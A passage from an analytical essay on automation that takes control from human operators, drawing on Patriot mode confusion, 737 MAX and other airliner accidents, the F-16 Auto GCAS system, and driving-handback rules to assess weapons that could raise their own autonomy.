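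Weapon Safe didn't remove the need for well-trained crews. Hawley found that each change to the design created a need for more training, and he wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends keeping the design consistent across versions of a system and clearly explaining to existing users any upgrade that changes it. This is especially important for a control whose effect depends on another setting, because an experienced operator may keep acting on the old rule.

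### Checking the mode logic before anyone uses it

Designers can look for such traps with a program called a model checker. They describe the machine as a set of states, with rules for moving between them, and describe the operator's beliefs about it in the same form. The program then checks every sequence of inputs the model allows and reports any in which the operator would be wrong about the machine's state.

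John Rushby demonstrated the method in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002). His example came from a NASA simulator study in which a crew set their MD-88 airliner to level off at a new altitude. As the autopilot began to level off, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the instruction to level off, and the aircraft climbed past the chosen altitude. Rushby's model checker found the same problem by itself.

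The Patriot example is small enough to check by hand. There are two engagement modes, two launcher settings, and either a hostile track or none, which makes eight combinations. The tactical director believed that moving the launchers to ready never fires a missile. That is false in only one case, when a battery in automatic mode has a hostile track and its launchers are in standby. A designer could require a separate confirmation in that case, or make the system drop to semi-automatic mode whenever its launchers go to standby.

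A real system has far more combinations, which is why a program is useful. If the weapon can also change its own mode, designers would have to include every trigger in the model and check what happens when one goes off just as an operator is giving an order. The method can't find a radar fault that is missing from the model, and it can test only beliefs someone has thought to write down. Commanders improvised the standby procedure during a war, so an earlier check would have caught the problem only if the designers had treated standby as something crews might use to hold fire.

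## Aircraft accidents after automation changed who was in control

Checking a machine's mode logic in advance does little good if one of its sensors later fails. Between 2008 and 2019, false sensor data led the automation on four airliners to push the nose down or cut the engines' thrust when the pilots hadn't asked for it. On a fifth, Air France 447, a sensor failure instead caused the autopilot to disconnect, leaving two startled pilots to fly. Airliners carry flight recorders, so investigators could reconstruct these events in more detail than they could the Patriot shootdowns.

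### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, these engines made the control column easier to pull than American rules allow. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to correct this. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the nose rose too far, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, says airliners don't normally fly in the conditions that call for MCAS.

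MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. When Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left sensor was reading about 21 degrees higher than the right. An engineer had fitted the left sensor the day before, and Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, concluded that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated it. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) gives a second-by-second account of the flight.

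MCAS activated when the crew retracted the flaps after take-off, and it moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which disables MCAS. The automatic trim made one more long movement, then only short ones for about two minutes. The pilots could not have known why extending the flaps helped, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. They then retracted the flaps without discussing it, and MCAS resumed. It activated 21 times over the next five minutes or so. The pilots kept bringing the nose back up with the electric trim switch, which stopped MCAS but also reset it, so it could act again five seconds after they released the switch.

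The symptoms were confusing. From lift-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the noise may have drowned out the turning of the trim wheel. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The pilots got no alert that the two angle sensors disagreed, because that alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. The captain called for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, but nearly four minutes passed before the first officer began reading it, and it didn't direct them to the switches that would have stopped MCAS.

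The crew had about nine minutes from the automatic trim's first activation. The captain kept control for most of that time, then handed over to the first officer without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. In the last minute, the automatic trim pushed the nose down for about 24 seconds in all, while the first officer trimmed it up for 10. By the end, holding the nose up took a pull of about 100 pounds, and the aircraft was diving. All 189 people on board died.

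The same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Its left sensor failed immediately after take-off and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, according to the transport minister's summary in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022). The aircraft crashed within minutes, killing 157 people. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, thinks a bird probably knocked off the sensor's vane.

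This time the crew should have known about MCAS, because Boeing had sent operators information about it four months earlier. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had also told airlines to pass on instructions for countering it, though without formal training.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's response mattered. Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing in their report and called the dive unrecoverable, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* explains that the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include both MCAS and the pilots' inadequate use of trim and thrust. Both may be right, since a crew can fail to prevent a dive that is unrecoverable once it begins. Either way,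 written instructions did not prepare this crew well enough.

### Qantas 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the three units that supplied data such as speed, altitude and angle of attack began to send brief false values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to false angles of attack by pitching the aircraft down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final investigation report by Australia's ATSB.

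The autopilot disconnected soon after the fault began, and numerous warnings appeared, most of them spurious, according to *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72*. The crew could tell that something was wrong, but not that the aircraft would pitch down. After a second pitch-down, they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about an hour later. Nobody died, but Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that 119 people were injured. The ATSB found that at least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened at the first pitch-down.

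### Turkish Airlines 1951, 2009

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with its autopilot and autothrottle on. The left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed -8 feet when the aircraft was actually at about 1,950 feet, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle reduced thrust as it would just before touchdown, while the autopilot kept flying the approach. As on the Asiana flight at San Francisco, the autothrottle was on but no longer maintaining the aircraft's speed.

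The pilots could see the false height and the falling airspeed. Three pilots were in the cockpit: a captain acting as instructor, a first officer gaining experience of the route, and a safety pilot observing the flight (Lacagnina, 2010, *Automation at Odds*). They didn't respond to the loss of speed until the control column shook just below 500 feet, by which time it was too late. At an ordinary descent of 700 to 1,000 feet a minute, they would have had one and a half to two minutes to notice. Nine people died and 120 were hurt.

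### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 another A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode that gives pilots fewer automatic protections.

The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots had to take over. *Final Report* (2012), by the French investigators at BEA, found that control inputs destabilised the flight path, that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it, and that they were late to recognise that the aircraft had left its path. The aircraft fell from cruising altitude into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board, according to AeroSafety World (2012).

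### Sensors and limits on authority

| Flight | What failed | What the automation did | How the pilots could counter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302 | One of two angle sensors | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | Trim switch, which stopped it briefly, or cutout switches, which stopped it for good |
| Qantas 72 | One of three data units | Pitched the aircraft down twice | Only after each movement had begun |
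| Turkish 1951 | One of two radio altimeters | Cut thrust to idle | Add thrust by hand |
| Air France 447 | Several speed probes together | Left the flying to the pilots | Nothing to override |

On the first four flights, the aircraft still had a working sensor or data unit. On the 737s, the software acted on one source without checking it against the other. The A330 had two good data units and still pitched down, so spare sensors help only if the software handles disagreements well. On Air France 447, the automation responded to disagreeing speed readings by disconnecting. But ice had blocked several probes at once, so comparing their readings could reveal a problem but couldn't establish the true speed.

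Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two activations without correction would reach the stop. Partial corrections only delayed this. If a pilot starts from neutral and undoes 80 percent of each 2.5-degree movement, half a degree remains after each correction, and the stabiliser hits the stop during the fifth activation.

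Boeing never moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees in its simulator tests of a false activation. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would undo each movement completely.

Boeing also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would react within three seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser about 0.81 degrees in that time and takes about nine seconds to move it 2.5 degrees. The assumption was wrong mainly about what pilots do first. The Lion Air captain reacted less than two seconds after the first activation, but he did so by pulling back on the column. On a 737 that normally interrupts nose-down electric trim, but Boeing had disabled this function while MCAS was operating. He didn't use the trim switch until MCAS had run for ten seconds.

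These assumptions affected how many sensors the rules required. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", which allowed a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The next category, "hazardous", would have allowed only 1 in 10 million, which generally means two sensors. Over the roughly 500,000 hours that KNKT estimates the MAX fleet had flown, the first limit permits five false activations and the second 0.05.

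Reliability figures alone might not have ruled out relying on a single sensor, even in the stricter category. Boeing had records of 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off, mostly from faulty angle sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one per 10 million hours. KNKT's estimate is ten times higher, but it is based on a single failure. The better argument against relying on one sensor is that the consequences of a failure were much worse than Boeing had assumed.

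### Notice, override and training

The Lion Air and Qantas crews had many warnings, while the Turkish crew had little more than an odd height reading and a falling speed. None of the crews got a plain statement of what the automation was doing and why, such as "thrust at idle because height reads -8 feet". A single message like that might have helped the Lion Air crew more than all the alarms did.

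The Turkish crew had the easiest override, because they only had to add thrust, but they didn't use it until the stall warning because they hadn't noticed that they needed to. The MAX crew noticed the problem at once, but the obvious override, the trim switch, stopped MCAS for only a few seconds. A pilot who saw MCAS start again could reasonably conclude that the switch didn't solve the problem, although long enough presses would have kept the aircraft under control.

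Training alone would not have prevented most of these accidents. Better preparation should have helped the Lion Air crew, whose first officer had previously struggled to identify the right checklist in a simulator. It might also have saved Air France 447, where the pilots didn't connect what they saw with an existing procedure. But more practice would not have stopped the first pitch-down from throwing Qantas passengers out of their seats. On the Turkish Airlines flight, the captain who was there to instruct also missed the falling speed.

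### What designers changed

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and required changes to most of the features that had failed. MCAS now compares both angle sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. When the nose rises too far, it can activate only once until the angle returns to a low value. Pressing the trim switch no longer resets it. Its total movement is limited so that the pilots can still fly with the column alone.

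Another monitor compares the two flight control computers and stops false trim commands from either. An alert that warns pilots when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree is now standard on every aircraft. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots need MCAS training that includes simulator sessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020).

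The FAA also no longer allows safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system to depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is a much more demanding standard than assuming the crew will react within three seconds.

Because MCAS now compares two sensors, a fault in either one makes MCAS unavailable. Boeing could accept that, since the aircraft can still be flown without MCAS and rarely needs it.

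Airbus changed the flight control software across its A330 and A340 fleets after Qantas 72, according to CAPA's *ATSB releases second report into Qantas A330-303 in-flight upset* (2009). Airbus made the change before investigators knew why the data unit had failed. That was sensible, because software that tolerates false data protects the aircraft whatever the cause of the fault.

The early advice after the Turkish crash was weaker. The Dutch Safety Board urged Boeing to emphasise its existing guidance against using the autopilot and autothrottle for an approach with a faulty radio altimeter. That guidance works only if the crew notices the fault and recognises its importance.

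### Saves that nobody records

A reader of accident reports sees the takeovers that ended badly. If the automation pushes the nose down for no reason and the pilot corrects it, there may be no report at all. If the automation prevents a real stall, the flight is simply uneventful. Suppose false takeovers happen at a rate f per flight hour and crews save a share s of them. Crashes then happen at a rate of

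f × (1 − s)

and a collection of crashes gives neither f nor s. These accidents therefore can't show that takeovers usually fail. On some fighter jets, a system that takes control to avoid hitting the ground has a much better record.

The evening before Lion Air 610 crashed, a different crew flew the same aircraft to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS activated 12 times. After three minutes and 40 seconds, the pilots turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, and they landed safely. They had some advantages. The captain knew that an engineer had just replaced the sensor, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped him.

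The captain reported that the speed and altitude displays had disagreed, but didn't mention the shaking control column, the cutout switches or the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. The airline's duty manager didn't consider the matter urgent, and the safety department didn't process the report until office hours the next morning. Without the crash, this recovery might have been recorded only as routine maintenance.

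Two of these three MAX flights with a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activations ended in a crash. With only three flights, the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent, and the flight that did not crash became widely known only because of the crash that followed. At the rate in Boeing's records, the chance of even one such sensor fault in the MAX's first 500,000 hours was about 5 percent. Two separate faults within five months were either very bad luck or a sign that the records understated the risk.

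The same altimeter on the Turkish aircraft had already malfunctioned twice without an accident. The pilot James Albright writes in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that radio altimeter faults were the airline's most common maintenance complaint on the 737-800. By his account, Boeing knew that such a fault could reduce thrust in flight and expected cockpit warnings to alert the crew. Crews probably coped nearly every time, so relying on the warnings would have looked justified until the crash.

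The selection problem makes it harder to estimate from these accidents how often takeovers fail, but they still show that one false signal, acting through automation the crew doesn't understand, can cause an accident even when qualified pilots have several minutes to respond.

### What would recur in a weapon

The fault most likely to recur is an override that expires. Suppose a ship's system switches itself to automatic fire and the operator cancels the change, but the condition that triggered it is still present. A system built like the original MCAS would switch back a few seconds later. An operator busy with something else could miss one of these changes, and the weapon might then fire without the operator knowing it was in automatic mode. A cancelled change should stay cancelled until a person re-enables automatic switching.

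Boeing's rule of one activation per event is less suitable for a weapon. An opponent could set off the automatic change, wait for the crew to cancel it, and attack while the system was locked out from making it again. The crew could still switch to automatic fire themselves if they noticed the attack in time.

A weapons programme could also be too optimistic about its operators. If it assumes that an operator will veto a false change of mode within three seconds, it may rate the false change as a minor hazard and then allow one sensor to cause it. But an operator may react quickly and use the wrong control, as the Lion Air captain did. Tests with ordinary crews, false alarms and repeated activations would be a better basis for the hazard rating than a standard reaction time.

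Jamming could make a radar's data unreliable, as ice did to the speed readings on Air France 447. If the weapon then switched to manual control, its crew would suddenly have to judge targets with poor data, possibly after a long quiet watch. If it stayed automatic, it might act on false data, as the Qantas computers did, and fire.

Some of the aviation remedies don't carry over well to weapons. Boeing could limit MCAS to a movement that pilots can counter with the column, but a missile launch has no small, correctable version. Even if a person had to renew the permission after each engagement, the first missile might still hit an airliner.

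Requiring two sensors to agree is also riskier for a weapon than for an aircraft. An aircraft flies almost normally without MCAS, but a ship may lose its crew if its gun doesn't fire during a real attack because the sensors disagree.

Pilots also physically feel many of the automation's mistakes. The Lion Air crew felt the pull on the column within seconds, though they didn't know its cause. An operator feels no such force when a weapon changes mode. The first physical sign may be a launch, and the people in danger may be in an aircraft many miles away.

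Finally, a weapon can't accumulate the operating record that an airliner can. By a common statistical rule, a system must run for about 3n hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in n hours. To show that it meets the limit of one false change in 10 million hours, a weapon would need to run in its automatic mode for about 30 million hours without one. The 737 fleet flew eight times that many hours in 17 years, whereas American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the 2003 war.

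## Automatic ground collision avoidance as a case for system takeover

The airliner accidents are evidence against letting a machine take control without the pilot's approval, but the best evidence for it comes from American fighter jets. On many F-16s, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and quickly returns control to the pilot.

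In these accidents, an aircraft with nothing wrong with it hits the ground. The pilot may have fainted during a hard turn, lost track of which way was up, or concentrated too long on a target. Such accidents account for a quarter of the fighters the US Air Force lost over forty years, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012). Extra training didn't prevent them, and experienced pilots were no safer. The Air Force also tried several warning systems, but an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to a warning. The warnings also had to come early to leave pilots time to react, so they were often unnecessary and pilots learned to ignore them.

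### How the system works

Throughout the flight, the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The software uses GPS to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map and compares the predicted path with the terrain. It scans a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft, which bends in the direction of any turn. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each to produce a side view of the terrain.

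The system does nothing as long as the recovery path clears the terrain, because the pilot still has time to pull up. If the path touches the terrain, the system flies the recovery, cancelling the pilot's inputs if necessary. The system includes a height buffer so that the recovery starts slightly before it would be too late.

A simplified calculation shows what the system gains by waiting. The height needed to recover from a dive is about

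h = v × sin γ × t + v² × (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) × g)

where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, t the time before the pull-up begins, n the strength of the pull-up in g, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, pulls 5 g and takes one second to roll upright. A warning has to come earlier, and the table allows the pilot five seconds to react to it.

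| Dive angle | Height at which an automatic recovery must start | Height at which a warning must sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 68 m | 285 m |
| 30° | 338 m | 963 m |
| 60° | 1,013 m | 2,095 m |

A pilot who dives at 30 degrees and plans to pull out at 500 metres is in no danger. The warning would still sound for nearly four seconds before he pulled out, but the automatic system would not interrupt him.

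### Why preventing the crash comes last

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of priority. The system must not cause an accident, must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, and must prevent collisions with the ground. When the third conflicts with either of the others, the system goes inactive. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL project's guide to open-source versions for civil aircraft, gives the example of a system that does nothing when it can't verify its orientation sensors, because acting might fly the aircraft into the ground.

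The system's purpose is ranked last because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and they would probably do so if it kept interrupting them. The engineers therefore had to find out how late a recovery must start so that pilots don't consider it a nuisance. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

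The nuisance budget is the time between that limit and the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. The system has to act within that time. An attentive pilot would normally have pulled up already, so the system rarely overrules anyone who is flying deliberately.

Automatic ground collision avoidance takes control when too little time remains for a warning. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that Air Force test crews regard a dive as routine if it leaves more than 8 seconds to react, and as high risk if it leaves less than 2.5 seconds. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested and trusted automatic recovery system.

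### The record so far

The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16 Block 40 and 50 aircraft in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-35 followed in 2019. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, published since then by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli branch cited 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

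One of the saved pilots was a student who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre over Arizona. The system rolled his aircraft upright and began to pull up, and he regained consciousness in time to pull harder himself.

Other saves are less clear, because someone has to judge what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves on the F-22, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot recovered by himself after an alert. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, which keeps the aircraft above a minimum height set by the pilot instead of following the terrain. Some pilots recover without the system. In December 2025, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot whose aircraft did not yet have Auto GCAS fainted and fell from 20,000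 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026).

According to the FAA VAIL project, no F-16 with Auto GCAS had flown into the ground in this way more than eight years after the first installations, which is the strongest claim for the system. But twelve saves are too few to establish how reliable it is. Even if it stopped twelve out of twelve certain crashes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent by the usual statistical standard. Much of the case for its reliability therefore comes from testing. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test programme. Lyons and colleagues say the design goal was a system that would have prevented up to 98 percent of past accidents.

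Auto GCAS can't prevent a crash if the equipment it depends on fails. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 in South Korea had a partial power failure 11 seconds after take-off, soon lost its inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS, and crashed. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor warned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system relies on the mission computer and wouldn't have worked if that had failed.

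### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots resisted the system fiercely at first, according to US Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). Lyons and colleagues surveyed test pilots and interviewed 15 of them about why they did or didn't trust it. The most important reason for trust was that it avoided false alarms. Pilots also trusted it because they had seen it work in tests and because it flew the recovery they would have flown themselves. Two arrows on the head-up display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so pilots could see it coming.

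Fifteen test pilots who knew the system well may not be typical. Later research covered pilots who fly with it in service. A survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots linked their trust to human factors, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a study meant to follow their trust over time.

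Too much trust would also be a problem. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes the system will always save him may fly more aggressively and use the arrows to judge how close to the ground he can get. Similarly, a captain who trusted his ship's automatic defences might sail closer to a hostile coast.

### What the analogy supports

Supporters of weapons that raise their own level of autonomy can make a strong argument from Auto GCAS. Few people object when a machine takes control from an unconscious pilot for a few seconds to save his life. A crew that can't respond to a missile in time also needs rescuing, so the ship could fire for them and then return to requiring their approval. Inagaki's analysis of rejected take-offs supports a similar exception. This argument is more careful than an argument from speed alone because it limits both when the machine may act and for how long.

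However, Auto GCAS doesn't measure whether the pilot is conscious. It treats the pilot as unable to act if he hasn't pulled up by the point when nearly any pilot able to do so would have. A weapon designed in the same way would raise its own level of autonomy only when almost no time was left to launch an interceptor, however busy its operators were. The analogy therefore supports a trigger based on the time left, not on workload.

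Systems that rely on other signs of incapacity can take over from people who are still able to act. The trade publication AIN (2026) reports that Garmin's Autoland system took over a King Air in Colorado in December 2025 after the cabin lost pressure. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. They let the system land the aircraft, so the mistake did no harm. A weapon that made the same mistake might fire before its crew could correct it.

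F-16 pilots can also start an automated recovery themselves if they realise that they are disoriented, and Auto GCAS remains as a backup in case they don't. A ship could likewise combine a switch for the captain with a last-second automatic response.

Waiting until the last second is riskier for a ship than for an F-16, though, because an interceptor may miss, while the pull-up nearly always works if it starts in time. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile, firing early enough to allow a second shot raises the ship's chance of stopping it to 96 percent, assuming the two shots are independent. A weapon that waited as long as Auto GCAS would often not have time for that second shot.

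### Where a weapon differs

Auto GCAS relies on unusually certain facts. Mountains don't move, surveyors have already mapped them, and the aircraft can measure its own position and speed. LeClair and colleagues note that errors in the map, the predicted path or the software's logic can still cause a false recovery. A weapon has a harder task because it must identify an object it may never have encountered. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado in 2003 measured the aircraft's position well enough to hit it but misidentified it. In *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, McDaniel thought high levels of automation suited functions that are very reliable and not very critical. Preventing a crash is as critical as any cockpit function, so Auto GCAS has to compensate by being very reliable. Automatic fire is just as critical but depends on a much less reliable judgement.

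When Auto GCAS makes a mistake, the person most at risk is usually the pilot it protects. LeClair and colleagues use this measure to decide whether such a system is worth having:

risk ratio = (collisions it fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without it

The system makes flying safer if the ratio is below 1. If 100 collisions would have happened without it, and it fails to prevent 2 of them and causes 5 others, the ratio is 7/100, or 0.07. Adding the collisions it fails to prevent to those it causes is reasonable when the same pilots face both risks. On a ship, the crew gets the protection, while airline passengers, who never agreed to the risk from mistakes, may bear much of it. The death tolls can also be very unequal. The missiles that hit USS Stark killed 37 people, and USS Vincennes killed 290 by shooting down an airliner. Counting only lives, automatic fire would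 have to prevent about eight attacks like the one on Stark to make up for one mistake like the one by Vincennes.

LeClair and colleagues also argue that the system need not be perfect. A crash is already likely when it acts, so it only has to do better than an average pilot would in the time left. They twice warn that this reasoning is "not generally applicable" to automated or autonomous systems. It applies to a weapon only if the target has been identified correctly. A ship's crew is already in danger when a missile is approaching, but if the ship mistakes an airliner for a threat, the passengers are in no danger until it fires.

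A mistaken pull-up usually just spoils a manoeuvre, and the pilot can override it and try again. It can be worse in cloud, where LeClair and colleagues point out that the pilot must check other instruments before knowing whether the system is wrong. A ship's crew may be able to destroy an interceptor launched by mistake while it is in flight, but they have only seconds to discover the mistake and can't undo anything once the interceptor hits.

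An enemy cannot disguise the terrain that Auto GCAS is built to avoid, but can jam or falsify the GPS it relies on. If the system detects the problem, it can switch off and leave the pilot no worse off than he would be without it. A weapon, by contrast, faces opponents who try to look harmless or to provoke it into firing.

Avoiding a collision is harder when the other object is moving, even if it isn't hostile. AFRL has developed a related system that also prevents collisions between aircraft. For all-round protection, the aircraft need to exchange their positions and speeds, and AFRL explains that no suitable data link was available for regular use. An enemy aircraft would not send accurate data.

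Finally, it is nearly always safe to assume that a pilot using Auto GCAS doesn't want to hit the ground. Landing is an exception, since the pilot means to touch the ground, and LeClair and colleagues recommend strongly suppressing activations during take-off and landing. An air-defence operator who does nothing is much harder to interpret, because he may be holding fire on purpose, as Captain Rogers did for a while on the Vincennes.

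### Missiles, crewed aircraft and people

How much these differences matter depends on what the weapon would shoot at.

| | Ground ahead of an F-16 | Missile approaching a ship | Crewed aircraft near a ship | Person on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine must establish | Where the ground and the aircraft are | That the object is a missile and will hit | Whose aircraft it is and what its pilot intends | Whether the person is a lawful target |
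| Who may die if it is wrong | Usually the pilot | The people in an aircraft mistaken for a missile | Aircrew or passengers | The person and anyone nearby |
| Can someone stop it in time? | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Can an enemy deceive it? | Only through its navigation | Yes, with decoys | Yes, with feints or false signals | Yes, and civilians may look like fighters |
| Does an operator's inaction show what he wants? | Nearly always | Often | No | No |

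An incoming missile is the closest match to a ground collision. It carries nobody, and no captain wants it to hit his ship. Its course and speed show roughly when it will arrive, so there is a real deadline. If the target turns out to be a decoy, the ship has wasted an interceptor. The remaining danger is that the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Strict limits on speed and height would protect airliners, but perhaps not a friendly fighter flying low and fast.

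The F-16's order of priorities would also work on a ship. The ship's system could stay inactive whenever it couldn't reliably identify the object, and the crew could still fire by hand. They would be no worse off than without the system, as long as they didn't rely on it. The first requirement, to do no harm, would have to cover everyone nearby as well as the crew.

When a crewed aircraft flies towards a ship, the machine can't calculate the most important fact, which is what the pilot intends. The aircraft may be attacking the ship, passing over it or lost, all on the same course. The pilot can also change his mind, so the predicted path doesn't establish that an attack is coming. The ship's crew has other options, such as calling the aircraft on the radio or waiting for a closer look. Firing only at the last safe moment would leave time for those, but the machine would still be killing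 people based on a guess about the pilot's intent.

The analogy is weakest for a weapon that attacks people on land. Someone walking across a field isn't on a collision course with anything, and the weapon would have to judge whether he is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. There is usually no deadline either. Auto GCAS overrides a pilot because he will probably die if it waits any longer, whereas a drone that has lost its radio link could fly home without attacking. Its side may lose an opportunity, but the delay doesn't endanger the operator.

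## Handing control back to a person: evidence from automated driving

Auto GCAS returns control of the aircraft within seconds, usually to a pilot who was flying it moments earlier. A weapon may stay in automatic mode for minutes or hours before someone has to take over because the attack has ended, a friendly aircraft has entered the area, or the radar has started to fail. In *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) cite researchers who argue that control may shift to the system only if the person can always take it back smoothly. They add that people who suddenly discover they must take over may struggle to regain control and lose track of the situation even further.

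The best measurements of handing control back to a person come from conditionally automated driving. The car drives itself on certain roads while the driver does something else, such as reading. When the car reaches its limits, it alerts the driver to take over.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for cars that keep their lane by themselves. This version covers speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It also specifies what happens when the driver has to take back control.

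| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Shows the request with a sound or vibration, stops any film or other activity on its screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger, with vibration if it is moving |
| 10 seconds or later | Begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver hasn't responded, braking gently to a stop with its hazard lights on |
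| After stopping | Turns the system off until the next time the engine starts |

After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. For an event known in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car must signal the driver to take over while there is still time to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds allowed for a handback, and it needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at the manoeuvre's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared. Yet the regulation requires a sensor range of only 150 metres at that speed, or about four seconds of driving. A stationary obstacle can therefore appear much too late for a handback, so allowing the driver ten seconds is possible only because the car brakes or steers around such obstacles by itself.

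The car must also check that the driver is available. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and within 15 seconds it asks the driver to take over. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the system turns off only once the driver is also paying attention, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver holding the wheel can also override the system by steering.

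Only a deliberate action by the driver can turn on the automated driving system, and only if the driver is available to take over. The case for letting a weapon raise its own autonomy reverses this condition, because a ship's operator failing to respond would be a reason to start automatic operation rather than end it. The difference makes some sense, since a car can stop when its driver doesn't respond, but a ship under attack has no equivalent option. But the weapon would then enter its most autonomous mode when nobody could take back control.

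### How long drivers take

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) used a dynamic simulator to compare takeovers under two time limits with ordinary manual driving. Drivers with less time decided and reacted faster, but their reactions were generally worse. A fast takeover may therefore indicate danger rather than skill.

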